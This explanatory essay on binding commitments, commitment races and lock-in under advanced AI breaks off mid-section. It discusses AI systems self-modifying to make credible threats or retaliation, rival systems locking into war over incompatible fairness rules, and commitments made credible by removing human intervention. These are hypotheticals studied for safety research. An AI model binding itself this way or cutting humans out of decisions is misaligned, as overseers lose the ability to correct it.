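# Binding commitments by actors with advanced AI, and whether they would close off later revision

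## What it means to bind oneself, and why it matters for the long term

A binding commitment is a step by which an actor removes its own option to act otherwise later, or makes that option much worse for itself. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road, and each wants the other to swerve. If neither does, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Suppose one driver, in full view of the other, pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, so that she can no longer swerve. The other driver can now avoid a crash only by swerving, so he does, and she gets the outcome she wanted because she gave up her own option to swerve.

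The table shows the payoffs, with the first driver's number first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and any others ranked the same way would also make the game Chicken.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

As long as both drivers keep their wheels, each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, and the payoffs don't settle who should give way. They could also choose at random. With these numbers, the stable mixture has each driver going straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred and average −0.1 each, a little worse than if both always swerved. If the first driver throws out her wheel, she can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. The second driver then gets −1 for swerving or −10 for going straight,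 and so swerves, which gives the first driver +1.

The trick depends on the second driver considering only future consequences. If she knew he would rather crash than reward someone for cornering him, she would keep her steering wheel. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for agents who lack this disposition and do not care whether someone's malicious past behaviour produced the choices they now face.

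### Credibility, and Schelling's claim

A commitment is credible when others believe it and therefore change what they do. If a driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel and the other driver doesn't see it, the only effect is to make a fatal crash more likely.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory in the 1950s. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. If the buyer announces that he will not go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him at least $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the written agreement.

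Few real bargainers can place such a bet, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They improvise instead, as when union leaders stir up their members until the leaders could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. Or a government sends negotiators whose position is fixed by a law that the legislature clearly will not reconvene in time to change. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the methods into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Discarding the wheel reduces freedom of action, and the house buyer's bet changes future payoffs.

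Schelling's general claim, which he carried over into *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In bargaining, weakness can be an advantage, and freedom may only be freedom to give in. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, then saw it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

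Schelling hedges the claim with "may", and his essay describes how the tactic of binding oneself can go wrong. He imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. He then supposed that the buyer and seller of a house bargain by post. Each letter binds its writer when signed, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Two letters can therefore cross, leaving both parties bound to incompatible prices and the house unsold.

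The Chicken payoffs show that even a small chance of both drivers committing can make commitment a bad bet. Suppose a driver who keeps her steering wheel comes out even with a rival who keeps his, but has to swerve if he has thrown his away. If she must decide before she can see what he has done, she is better off throwing out her wheel only if the chance that his is already gone is below one in ten. If the loss from a crash is 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. Schelling noted that awareness of this risk deters commitment. But it also gives each side a reason to commit early and make sure the other side hears about it.

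### Threats, promises and conditions

The driver without a steering wheel has committed herself unconditionally to going straight. A conditional commitment, such as a threat or a promise, requires different actions depending on what others do or have committed to. Someone who makes a threat commits to doing harm if the other side acts against his wishes. In a promise, he commits to doing what the other side wants, usually in return for something and usually when he would do better by cheating. Slantchev treats both as conditional moves that a state can use to deter another from acting or compel it to act.

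Schelling used a small game between two players, North and East, to show why it matters that a commitment is conditional. North can leave things alone or make a move that benefits him at East's expense. East can reply in a way that hurts them both. If East commits in advance to one action regardless of what North does, North still makes his move. If East commits to the harmful reply only in the event that North moves, North stays put. In a variant of the game, that threat is not enough, because East would exploit North's restraint if left free to do so, and North would rather be punished than exploited. East then has to commit both to punishing the move and to not taking advantage of North if he holds back.

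Someone who makes a threat would rather not carry it out, both when he makes it and when the time comes to act on it. He will not have to if it works, but if it fails, he has nothing left to deter, and only his commitment still pushes him toward an act that hurts both sides. Both sides then want a way out, though they may disagree about which one. A threat does not have to hurt its target more than the person making it, and Slantchev sets out to disprove the common belief that it does. In Schelling's example, a driver may successfully threaten to smash an old car with a new one, provided the other driver believes him.

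Promises are also useful because nobody will deal with a party that cannot make them. Schelling pointed out that corporations benefit from their legal right to be sued, because a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money. He also described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would happily promise not to, and both would be better off if the promise were binding, but they may find no way to make it so.

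### Who can undo a commitment

Commitments differ in who can revoke them. The maker can revoke some alone, as when a minister abandons a position on which she has staked her reputation and accepts the damage. The parties can undo others, such as contracts and most treaties, by mutual consent. Some cannot be undone by anyone, such as a driver's commitment not to swerve in a game of chicken once she has thrown the steering wheel out of the car.

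A commitment that both parties can cancel by agreement works well for promises. The person who receives a promise normally wants it kept, and if circumstances change so that he no longer does, he can release the maker and nobody loses. The same arrangement is useless for threats. Once a threat has failed, both sides would agree to drop it, and a target who foresees this has no reason to take the threat seriously. Schelling therefore held that a threat or a final offer must in effect be a commitment to a third party whom the opponent cannot reach.

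The other side can often negotiate with the third party, though. In the house sale, the seller can offer the person who took the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and he will get nothing. Schelling suggested that the buyer bet with so many people that gathering them all would cost too much. In a related example, he imagined institutions whose whole business would rest on a reputation for never renegotiating.

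Hard bargaining therefore pushes actors toward irrevocable commitments, because a commitment is weaker when the other side can see a way out of it. But people also need a way out to correct mistakes. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out her steering wheel can't swerve if she then notices that the oncoming driver has fallen asleep.

### The commitment problem

The drivers in Chicken gain by binding themselves. In many other conflicts, someone would like to be bound but cannot be. A commitment problem, like the one between the prisoner and his kidnapper, exists when a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one side cannot assure the other that it will keep its word later.

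States also have commitment problems, which the political scientist James Fearon used in 1995 to help explain why they fight wars that destroy part of what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems. In the model, two parties dispute a pot of resources. War gives each a chance of winning the whole pot, minus what the fighting destroys. A bargain gives each a fixed share and destroys nothing, so both are better off with peace. They fight when they cannot agree on who would win or cannot trust each other to keep to the terms.

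Shifting power can destroy that trust even between parties who agree on all the facts. In an invented example, two sides could go to war over a pot of 100. The winner would keep the pot for good, and the war would cost each side 10. This year the declining side would have a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 60 to it and 20 to the rising side. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives the declining side between 60 and 80 to war. Next year the odds will be reversed, so the rising side could get 60 by fighting and will leave its rival at most 40. Whatever share the declining side gets today, it expects to have 40 or less within a year, while attacking now is worth 60 to it.

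The rising side would gladly promise not to reopen the deal, but it cannot make that promise binding, because its new strength will remove any punishment it might have faced for breaking its word. In the example, war comes because the shift in the odds (40 points) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (20). If power had shifted more slowly, some deal would have held. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that such large, rapid shifts are the common mechanism behind several kinds of war, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack.

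Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI because its capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and might grow even faster if AI systems come to improve themselves. One of his remedies is to cap the growth of capabilities, which addresses the shift in power without making the promise any stronger. He writes about conflict between AI systems and humanity, but the same reasoning would apply to two states or two companies if one were gaining power faster than the other.

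### Lock-in

Most commitments do not affect the distant future. A house buyer's commitment, for example, ends when the house changes hands. The long-term concern is about commitments that outlast the bargain they served, an outcome called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) applies the term to features of humanity's long-term future. Before lock-in, there is "notable uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long-run"; afterwards, there is "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". Human extinction would count, as would a point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely ever to leave it. Lock-in can also be gradual. A dominant actor might first secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and decide exactly what to preserve along the way.

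Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by what is likely to happen. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), had defined it by what anyone is able to do, so that lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it requires saying who has the ability, which becomes awkward once someone has built entities that do not want certain changes. They concede that their own definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess in the same class as a society that has thought for a long time, is unlikely to change its mind, and remains open to doing so. This drawback matters for binding commitments, because a society that has merely made up its mind has given up no options.

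Advanced AI matters here because earlier attempts at permanence depended on people, who die, change their minds and rebel. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI systems able to do everything a person can do could preserve a detailed set of goals without loss and staff the institutions that pursue them. More speculatively, it argues that rivals could jointly design such systems around a compromise and give them the power to enforce it, which would offer a way around the commitment problem. Both ideas assume that developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody had learned to do when the paper was written. Whether a rival could check what such a system would do is a further question.

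### Four positions

People who take these possibilities seriously disagree about what actors with such tools would do and what they should do. Some expect powerful actors to hurry to bind themselves, because whoever does so first forces everyone else to adapt. Others want rivals to make binding agreements early, while none of them can dominate the rest and before a shift in power makes their promises worthless. Others want civilization to keep its major decisions open until people have investigated and debated facts and values at length. More optimistic people expect that actors capable enough to make such commitments will also be capable enough to see the danger of making them hastily, and will avoid it.

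## The case that powerful actors will hurry to bind themselves

The argument that powerful actors will hurry to bind themselves comes mainly from Kokotajlo, an AI researcher whose 2019 post gave the "commitment races" problem its name. In a commitment race, each actor gains by binding itself before the others do, so all of them bind themselves sooner than is good for them. People had been discussing versions of the problem online since 2009, and Kokotajlo tried to state it generally.

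His claim covers only consequentialists in his narrow sense, meaning agents who ignore how they came to face a choice. Other writers reply that actors capable enough to bind themselves would also be capable enough to stay out of the race.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo calls consequentialists bullies because they will happily threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even incentives meant to exploit them. Faced with a credible threat, they give in if they expect that to be less bad than the threatened harm.

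Reputation can stop this. A child who cares only about consequences may still refuse to hand over his lunch money if he thinks paying today would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation settles most ordinary cases, where little is at stake in any one encounter. He worries about encounters where the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that giving in looks better.

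When two such actors meet, each will yield to a commitment the other has already made, and each knows this. The one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. It can claim most of whatever the two have to divide, or extract concessions by threatening serious harm. The victim's only protection is to have already committed to not giving in. So even an actor that doesn't want to exploit anyone has a reason to bind itself early.

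Kokotajlo doubts that repeated dealings always weaken this advantage, even though a victim can punish a bully next time. He points to the folk theorem, a result in game theory about players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future. Among such players, a huge range of arrangements can be stable, including very lopsided ones, because each player expects punishment for departing from the arrangement. The theorem doesn't determine which arrangement they will end up with, and an actor that commits early may be able to choose it.

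*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, gives a more everyday example of commitment used for bullying. Ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The survey also supports the general claim that the power to commit, used carefully, usually strengthens whoever has it. But it matters what the actor commits to, because others can exploit an agent that has bound itself to cooperate inflexibly by adapting their strategies to its commitment.

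### What counts as committing first

In Kokotajlo's sense, an actor moves first if it binds itself before taking account of its rival's commitments, and the rival takes account of its commitment before choosing, regardless of which acts earlier in time. Actors learn about each other over time, each in its own order, and a consequentialist accommodates the commitments it has learned about so far.

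An AI system can move first in Kokotajlo's sense before it exists. For example, a system switched on in 2030 might predict that a rival, not yet built, will insist on most of a disputed resource whatever it finds when it arrives. If the older system therefore plans to settle for a small share, the rival has moved first.

Knowledge can then be a handicap. An actor that studies its rivals before binding itself may discover a commitment to which its best response is to give way. It can avoid this by binding itself first, so the race discourages the inquiry that would improve the commitments. No real agent can see all the implications of what it knows at once, so each has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before it binds itself. Kokotajlo expects the race to shorten that time.

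Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is especially strong in acausal bargaining, in which parties who may never communicate predict what the others would do and act on those predictions. Other agents in effect observe an agent's thoughts, so it cannot bluff. It could respond by becoming "updateless", which means following the policy that looked best when it made the change, whatever it learns afterwards. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once. He is not sure that acausal trade is real, but the basic argument holds without it, as the drivers in Chicken and the victims of ransomware show.

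### Two ideas of fairness

The race can also end in disaster for actors that only want to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems with at least human-level general abilities think briefly about game theory and commitment races. Each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand that exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand that exceeds the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

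Both solutions are rules for picking a reasonable deal. John Nash's rule, from 1950, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured against what that side would get with no deal. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should instead get the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. The two rules pick the same deal when the sides are in symmetrical positions, but they can pick quite different deals otherwise.

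Suppose the two systems dispute 100 units of energy and get nothing without a deal. System A can use all 100 units, but system B can use no more than 50. Nash's rule chooses the split with the largest product, which gives them 50 each, because 50 times 50 is 2,500 while 60 times 40 is only 2,400. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could have used. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to Nash's, A demands about 67 units and B demands 50, for a total of about 117. Both consider their own demands fair and regard the other as a bully.

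Either system could have avoided the war by waiting to learn which rule the other used. But a system that waits might find that the other has committed to something much more one-sided than either rule, and that giving in is now its best option.

### Demanding 60%

Two sides can also make incompatible commitments without disagreeing about fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), by DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, gives an example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. After one system locks in its demand, some time passes before the other verifies it. If both lock in their demands within that interval, the demands add up to 120% of the resource, and neither successor can back down.

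Schelling's house buyer and seller had the same problem when their letters crossed in the post. Faster communication would have helped them, but it would not be enough for the two AI systems, because each also needs time to check that the other's commitment is real.

DiGiovanni doubts that adding an escape clause would necessarily solve this problem. With the clause, each system would demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But each system might reason that a rival who can see the clause will exploit it by demanding a great deal, forcing the system to withdraw its own demand. Both would then prefer to leave the clause out, and their demands would again be unconditional.

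An actor that commits to demanding 60% of a resource can still decide later how to use its share. But DiGiovanni also counts changes to an AI's values or decision-making as commitments. An actor that binds itself this way to win a larger share may also settle what it will use the share for. He also warns that AI systems, or the people working with them, might hastily make crude commitments that rule out better ways of bargaining later.

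Actors who want their commitments to be believed may also take decisions away from the people who could correct a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives actors an extra reason to hand such decisions to AI agents.

### When haste pays

Whether actors race depends on how much they lose by committing before they have thought things through. In an example with invented numbers, two actors are dividing a resource worth 100, and each can commit early or late. If only one commits early, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both commit early or both commit late, each gets 50.

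However, an actor that commits early knows less about what it wants and what the resource is good for, so its share is worth only a fraction *h* of what it would otherwise have been worth. If *h* is 0.9, the actor loses a tenth of the value by committing early. The table shows what each actor ends up with, with the first actor's result listed first.

| | Second actor commits late | Second actor commits early |
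|---|---|---|
| **First actor commits late** | 50, 50 | 20, 80*h* |
| **First actor commits early** | 80*h*, 20 | 50*h*, 50*h* |

Economists have long studied games of this form. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), a paper on timing games, credits Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) with a foundational framework in which players choose whether to act early or wait.

Committing early is better against a rival who commits late if 80*h* is more than 50, so *h* must exceed 0.625. It is better against a rival who commits early if 50*h* is more than 20, so *h* need only exceed 0.4. These two thresholds divide the possible values of *h* into three regions.

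**When *h* is above 0.625, both actors commit early**, because that is the better choice whatever the other does. If *h* is 0.8, for example, an actor that commits early gets 64 instead of 50 if its rival commits late, and 40 instead of 20 if its rival commits early. Both end up with 40, though they would have had 50 each if both had waited. Even an actor that understands this can't avoid it alone, because it would get only 20 if it waited while the other committed early.

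**If *h* is between 0.4 and 0.625, each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.** Suppose *h* is 0.5. An actor that expects its rival to wait should also wait, and get 50 instead of 40. If it expects its rival to rush to commit, it should rush too, and get 25 instead of 20. The outcome is therefore stable whether both wait or both rush. Rushing is the better choice only if the actor thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will rush. If *h* is 0.6, a chance of just over one in six is enough. Reassurance could prevent a race in this range, because an actor that can see its rival waiting has no reason to rush.

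**If *h* is below 0.4, there is no race**, because waiting is better whatever the other actor does. If *h* is 0.3, an actor that commits early gets 24 instead of 50 when its rival waits, and 15 instead of 20 when its rival also commits early. Even an actor certain that its rival will rush does better by accepting the smaller share and using it well.

In this example, the most harmful races are also avoidable. Just above 0.4, each actor loses almost 30 of the 50 it could have had, but both would be content to wait if they trusted each other to do so. Above 0.625, where the race is hard to stop, each loses less than 19.

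The example probably understates how far a race can go, because it allows only two dates. Economists who study when rival firms invest often use models in which firms can act at any moment. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, recount a classic result by Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) about markets with a first-mover advantage. Fear that a competitor will act first makes firms act sooner than is optimal, to the point where the leader can expect to earn no more than the follower.

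The same reasoning applies to the invented example if *h* rises gradually from near zero to one as the actors learn more, and either can commit at any time. As long as the first to commit gets more than the 20 left for the other, each actor wants to commit slightly before its rival. This moves the first commitment earlier, to the point where 80*h* equals 20, at *h* = 0.25. Each actor can then expect 20, although both could have had 50 by waiting.

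Steg and Thijssen also describe markets in which the firm that moves second does better. Each firm then wants the other to move first, and both may accept the costs of waiting. An actor is in that position if committing now would lose it more than three-quarters of the value of its share, because it would end up with less than the 20 it could get by letting its rival go first.

The two-date example also assumes that actors who both commit early split the resource evenly. If they might instead lock in incompatible demands and get nothing, as DiGiovanni's systems could, rushing is less attractive. With *h* at 0.8 and a more than 50% chance of such a clash, an actor that knows its rival will rush does better by waiting. But it would still like to be the only one to commit early, so the game becomes a version of Chicken.

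Nobody has measured *h* for a state or an AI system, and it need not be the same for both sides. An actor that already knows what it wants, such as one that wants as much territory as possible, loses little by committing early, while a society still working out its values could lose a lot. If *h* is 0.95 for the first and 0.3 for the second, the first commits early and gets 76, and the second waits and gets 20. Each actor also has to rely on its own estimate of *h*, and it will overestimate *h* if it doesn't realize how much it has left to learn.

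### Would anyone be so foolish?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that advanced AI systems would never make such bad commitments, since even people can foresee the results. He replies that the systems will want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but will also want to influence other agents who may already be learning about them. He argues that the second motive will push them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. When they commit, they might not yet be as smart as people in all the relevant ways, and even systems wiser than people could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

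He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass it to the other. Both do well if they keep passing. But each would rather take the larger part just before the other does, and if both reason backward from the last turn, the first player takes it immediately. Similarly, the actors in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing earlier.

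Another objection is that threats, submission to threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society today, so there is little reason to expect anything different from AI. Kokotajlo's main reply is that people are bad at binding themselves. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine how badly things would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. An AI might be able to commit itself to devastating retaliation just by altering its code, and he expects that other agents would find an AI's commitments much easier to believe than a person's.

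If he is right, the fact that people rarely make threats is weak evidence about AI, because people may hold back more because they can't commit than because they have good sense. But whether AI systems can bind themselves in ways that rivals believe is a technical question. He asserts in his post that they can, but he doesn't show how.

He also expects the usual deterrents to bullying to be weaker. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because a devastating threat can outweigh the value of looking tough. They may also not believe that there are other powerful agents around who will bully them if they show weakness, which would make them more willing to give in to a threat. This last point matters less in a world with several rival AI powers, since each would know that the others were watching.

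Finally, Kokotajlo points out that brutal threats and costly fights happen among people, especially under anarchy, and that AI should be less prone to them than people are. This sets a higher standard for AI but doesn't show that AI will behave worse than people.

A third objection is that any AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments of that form, and so could not hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

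He labelled the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and wrote that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. He argued that the stakes were high enough for the problem to deserve far more thought than it had received, but he did not claim that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. He later added that the post had held up so far, and in September 2020 he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

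He also suggested that solving bargaining could matter even more than giving AI the right values. An AI with good values might do so much damage fighting agents with other values that people would wish they had built a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal. He himself resolved to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, but by 2019 he was glad that he had not been able to bind himself to it.

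## The case for binding agreements made early

The actors in Kokotajlo's race bind themselves to get more than their rivals. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that rivals could also bind themselves to share, and that perhaps they should do so soon, before anyone knows who would otherwise win. The paper was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly everything a person can.

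Moorhouse objects to waiting until people have reflected, because some agreements help everyone involved only while the outcome is unknown. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but not once lightning has struck the house. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development and progress accelerates sharply, would settle many questions about who ends up with what, so agreements that depend on not knowing the answers would have to be made before it.

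### Three kinds of deal

Some of these deals would fix each party's share. If the United States and China each feared ending up with almost nothing, both might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on the whole. Mutual insurance works the same way. Members pay into a common pot, which compensates any member who falls ill or loses a house to fire.

Other deals depend on how much there will be to share. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each get 100 units of resources if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two cases are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, so the gamble is worth its average of 55 units to her. Bob cares about proportional changes, so it is worth a guaranteed 31.6 units to him. Annie can therefore insure him. Bob pays her 30 units if the total is large, and she pays him 8 if it is small. Her average rises to 66 units, and Bob's gamble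 becomes worth about 35.5 guaranteed units to him.

Moorhouse's remaining deals depend on how unsettled moral questions are answered. Suppose Ava and Ben each expect to own 50 units, and there is a 10% chance that the total view in ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing they contain, is correct. Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values units equally either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the total view is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, and the good that Ava expects to do nearly doubles. In a large market, she could trade away everything she would own if the total view is wrong, and so own up to ten times as much if it is correct. She and Ben would need a judge they both trusted. Moorhouse suggests a future AI model, which would answer a question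 they had worded in advance.

Private parties can go to court if someone breaks a deal, but courts may not help with wealth that nobody owns yet. If governments auctioned rights to sunlight or distant stars, as the United States has auctioned radio frequencies, people could commit money they already had. If governments gave the rights away, people would have to commit a future windfall, and common-law courts generally don't let anyone sign away income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If the rights were not tradeable, people could trade only their political influence over how society used the resources.

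Moorhouse would allow some private deals, but he thinks deals between major powers are the most promising and the hardest to bring about. These deals also matter most for lock-in, because a single agreement could settle who controls most of what humanity will ever use.

### A certain half or a gamble on the whole

In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Both believe that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that each has a 50% chance of gaining it. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They can instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

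The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so the case for the deal depends on how the two powers feel about risk. Moorhouse assumes that each tenfold increase in what they control is worth the same to them, which economists call logarithmic utility. If a tenfold increase is worth one point, 10,000 units are worth 4 points and 1 unit is worth none. The gamble averages 2 points, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The even split gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

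Each side would accept anything above 100 units, so 200 units are enough to satisfy both. They can divide the surplus of 9,800 however they like. Any split between 1% and 99% is better for both than the gamble.

Suppose the odds are uneven and the United States wins with probability *p*. The gamble is then worth 4*p* points to the United States and 4(1 − *p*) to China, while half the total, 5,000 units, is worth about 3.7 points to either country. The United States therefore prefers an even split only if *p* is below about 0.92 (3.7/4), and China prefers one only if *p* is above about 0.08. Outside that range, the likely winner will insist on more than half.

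The United States would accept no less than 10,000^*p* units, and China no less than 10,000^(1 − *p*). The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
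| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

On these assumptions, a power with a 90% chance of winning everything would settle for 40% of it. Few governments have faced such a choice, and it is hard to say whether any would be so cautious.

### What waiting costs

The surplus shrinks as the odds move away from even, and it shrinks faster the further they move. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and news will soon change that to either 70% or 90%, both equally likely. The surplus will rise from 8,409 to 9,353 if the chance becomes 70%, or fall to 6,016 if it becomes 90%. The average is 7,685, so both sides should expect the surplus to shrink.

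The same is true at any odds. Both minimum demands grow ever faster as the chance of winning rises, so the surplus left after meeting them is a concave function of *p*. This means that a change in *p* in one direction reduces the surplus by more than an equal change in the other direction would increase it. News can't be expected to favour either side on average, because two rational powers with the same information would already have adjusted their estimate.

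Moorhouse concludes that both powers should want a deal as early as possible, even if one is already well ahead. The leader has some reason to wait, because its terms would improve on average. But the other side can offer it a larger share for agreeing now and still leave both better off than if they had waited.

However, the shrinking surplus overstates what the two powers lose by waiting if they would make a deal later anyway. They would still have all 10,000 units to divide. They would lose only certainty about their shares, and that loss may be small if the wait is short. The next table, which is not Moorhouse's, extends his example to show this. The odds start even, and the powers wait until news favours one of them, with each equally likely to be favoured. Then they make a deal that splits the surplus equally.

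| When they make the deal | Worth to each side now, in certain units | Value an early share must keep |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5,000 | |
| When one side has a 90% chance | 4,587 | 92% |
| When one side has a 99% chance | 2,052 | 41% |
| Never, so the winner takes all | 100 | 2% |

The last column allows for the value that a share loses when an actor commits early, as in the earlier example of two actors. If an early share keeps more of its value than the percentage shown, the powers should make the deal at once; otherwise, they should wait.

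On these numbers, two powers that would lose a tenth of the value of their shares by deciding now should wait until the odds reach 90 to 10. Waiting until one side is 99% sure of winning makes sense only if they would lose more than half of that value by deciding now. The case for making a deal before the contest is nearly over is therefore much stronger than the case for making one immediately. But if they wait, they may never make a deal, and each side would then be left with a gamble worth 100.

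Moorhouse's calculation leaves out what people might learn by waiting, but he treats hasty decisions as the main objection to early deals. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Moorhouse would limit such mistakes with caps on what anyone can stake and rules for voiding ill-judged deals.

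### Bolder powers, disputed odds and everyone else

If both powers valued every unit equally, the surplus would disappear. At even odds, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, half a unit more than an even split. An actor that wanted as much territory or computing power as possible would value units this way. It might still make a deal to avoid the cost of the contest, as the parties in Fearon's model of war do, but Moorhouse's example includes no such cost.

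The surplus is smaller if the powers are less cautious. Elsewhere in the paper, Moorhouse uses a square-root utility function, under which 10,000 units are worth only twice as much as 2,500. With that function, the gamble at even odds is worth 2,550 units to each power, and the surplus falls to about 4,900. An even split is then acceptable to both only if *p* is between about 0.30 and 0.70. The surplus also shrinks if the loser keeps more. With logarithmic utility and a winner who leaves the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the gamble is worth 3,000 to each, and the surplus is 4,000.

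The two powers may also differ in their attitude to risk. At even odds, one that values every unit equally won't accept less than half, while a cautious one will accept anything above 100 units. The less cautious power could therefore hold out for as much as 99%. This gives each government a reason to look less worried about losing than it is, so negotiating a deal meant to spare both sides a gamble could become a contest to seem more willing to gamble.

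Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but his result still holds if both are quite overconfident. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, and the two demands still fit within the total. Above about 92%, they no longer fit. With the square-root function the limit is about 70%, and if both sides value every unit equally, any overconfidence rules out a deal.

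Disagreement is a bigger problem for the argument about timing. If a government believes its rival underestimates it, it will expect events to change the rival's mind and lead to better terms later. If both governments believe this, both will wait to make an agreement.

An early deal could also hurt people who have no part in it. Moorhouse's basic case for early deals is that everyone who makes one expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. That is plausible if one of the two powers would otherwise take everything. But suppose there is a 25% chance that neither will come to dominate, and that the rest of the world would then keep 4,000 of the 10,000 units. Without a deal, the rest of the world would get 1,000 units on average. If the two powers bind themselves to divide everything, it gets nothing.

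Moorhouse also argues that a divided future would be better from an impartial point of view. A single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go. Two systems could compete and learn from each other, and people with different values could trade. These are good reasons to prefer two powers to one, but they don't show that two are better than many.

Moorhouse compares early deals to choices behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea that the economist John Harsanyi and later the philosopher John Rawls used to think about justice. People who don't know what position they will hold in society have a reason to choose rules that are good for everyone. Moorhouse admits that the parties to these deals would be behind only a partial veil, since they know something about their prospects. The leaders of a small country, for example, already know that they will not be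 one of the two powers dividing the world.

### Would the winner keep its word?

Suppose the two powers agree on an even split, and ten years later one of them discovers that it could take everything. It can keep 5,000 units by honouring the deal or get 10,000 by breaking it, and its rival can no longer punish it. This is an extreme commitment problem, because the deal has to hold after the kind of shift in power that led both sides to want it. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

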